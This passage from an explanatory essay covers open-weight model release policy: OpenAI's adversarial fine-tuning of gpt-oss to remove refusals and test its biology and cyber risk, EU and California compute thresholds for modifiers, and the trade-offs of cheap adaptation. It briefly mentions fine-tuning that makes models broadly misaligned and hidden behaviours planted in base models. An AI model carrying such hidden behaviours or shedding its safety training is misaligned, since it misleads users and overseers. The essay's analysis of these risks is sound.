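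### Testing a model before giving it away

Small amounts of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so a developer that publishes weights has to consider what other people could turn the model into, as well as how the released version behaves. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, observe that developers of recent open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace's team fine-tuned the larger one to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

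They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Their baseline was OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on all the others. On four further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Fine-tuning barely helped with cybersecurity. In simulated networks, every model tested, o3 included, scored 0% without hints. Most of the failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time or persisting with a promising approach,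 and the model had already had extensive training in these skills.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

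This was a much more demanding test than counting refusals, because OpenAI used its best training methods against its own model. It still gives an estimate rather than an upper limit, because Wallace and colleagues had a fairly small set of training tasks, gave the model simple tools, and did not restore the biology text that OpenAI had left out of pretraining. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such cut. So this milder form of filtering seems to have had little effect.

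The comparison with other open models may have made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, since the team did not fine-tune the others in the same way. A larger problem is that such comparisons can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each new open model scores only three points above the best existing one, each release looks harmless by comparison, but after ten releases open models have gained 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also assess absolute risk. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach the High level if progress continues, and that safe releases will then need new methods, such as preventing users from tuning a model towards certain tasks.

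A developer of open models has to put nearly all its protections in place before release. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered the pretraining data, trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and tested a version with the refusals removed. After release, the developer's only remaining control is the licence. It may influence a company with assets and a reputation to lose, but an anonymous attacker can ignore it.

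### When a modifier becomes responsible in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider.

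The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* treat anyone who modifies a model as the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

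Many modifiers won't know or be able to estimate how much computation the original model took. In those cases, the Commission instead uses a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

Developers often estimate training computation as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. LLaMA, with 65 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 1.8 × 10²³. LIMA's thousand examples contain about 750,000 tokens, and ten passes through them take about 2.9 × 10¹⁸. The modification that turned LLaMA into a fairly good assistant therefore falls about 62,000 times below the threshold. Even by the fixed amount for modifiers who don't know the original figure, it is 11,000 times too small. To cross the line, the team would have had to train on some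 467 billion tokens, which is more than four times as much as Olmo 3's main midtraining stage.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. They then have to document only their own changes and new training data, unless the model poses a systemic risk. In that case, they take on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. A company that fine-tunes a model through the original developer's service may not count as the modifier, because the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who made the change.

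The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

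### How California counts fine-tuning

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that a developer applies to an earlier model. If a company pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. Because reinforcement learning takes a growing share of computation, a rule that counted only pretraining would miss such models.

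The total matters less for outside firms, because the act defines a frontier developer by the computation that the person has used or intends to use. A small firm that fine-tunes someone else's very large model apparently does not become a frontier developer. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did address such firms. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. This compute threshold is close to a third of 10²⁶, but unlike the European threshold, it did not vary with the size of the original model.

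### Is computation a good test?

A threshold based on computation has practical advantages. Developers plan and budget for computation, so they can tell before training starts whether a rule will apply, and a regulator can check the figure without having to settle what counts as a dangerous ability. The European Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to use a lot of new data, which is a reason to ask for a copyright policy and a data summary. A relative threshold adjusts for model size, because training on the same data takes more computation in a larger model. The rule also exempts the many people who make small, harmless changes.

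Computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on six thousand examples of insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and an edit like Astra's needs no training run. Training that improves a model's abilities can also stay below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind o1's large gain over GPT-4o took less than a tenth as much computation as pretraining. An outside company that made the same improvement to someone else's model would stay well below the one-third threshold. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 20%, without any of them crossing it.

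The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its computation criterion, and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Its underlying test, whether the model has changed significantly, is better, but applying it means testing each modified model, which costs money and produces results that people can dispute. A reasonable compromise would keep computation as an automatic trigger for paperwork and add a short set of tests for anyone who modifies a very capable model and offers it to the public. The Commission already has a similar option for original models, which it can designate as systemic risks based on their abilities or impact, regardless of how much computation they took.

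### Wider choice and weaker accountability

People who welcome cheap adaptation point out that it gives organisations an alternative to the models a few large companies sell. Bridgewater could pay once to adapt a model to its own judgement, then run it cheaply. A hospital could adapt a model without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of a small language could adapt one without waiting for a large developer to support their language. Open weights also help outsiders check claims about AI. Researchers could rerun Astra's edit within weeks because they could download the same Qwen model.

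This freedom still depends on a small number of pretrainers. Someone who moves from a closed model to an open one no longer has to worry about the owner withdrawing it, but still depends on pretraining data that the new model's developer may never have described. The base model may also have hidden behaviours that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal, like those Kane and colleagues planted in theirs. If the few companies that publish strong models stop doing so, people who adapt them can keep using the old ones but will fall behind.

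Those who worry about cheap adaptation point out that a company hosting a model can spot repeated misuse and close the account, whereas the publisher of an open model may never learn of it. It can also be unclear who is responsible, because the original developer did not make the change and the adapter is usually too small to count as the new model's provider. Under European law, an adapter that builds the model into a product may still be the provider of an AI system and have to meet the separate rules for those systems. But such rules do little about someone who adapts a model in private and intends harm.

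Both the benefits and the dangers grow as downloadable models become more capable. Fine-tuning is already cheap, so making it cheaper would change little compared with publishing a much stronger base model. At present, the developer usually decides alone whether to publish such a model, based on its own tests.
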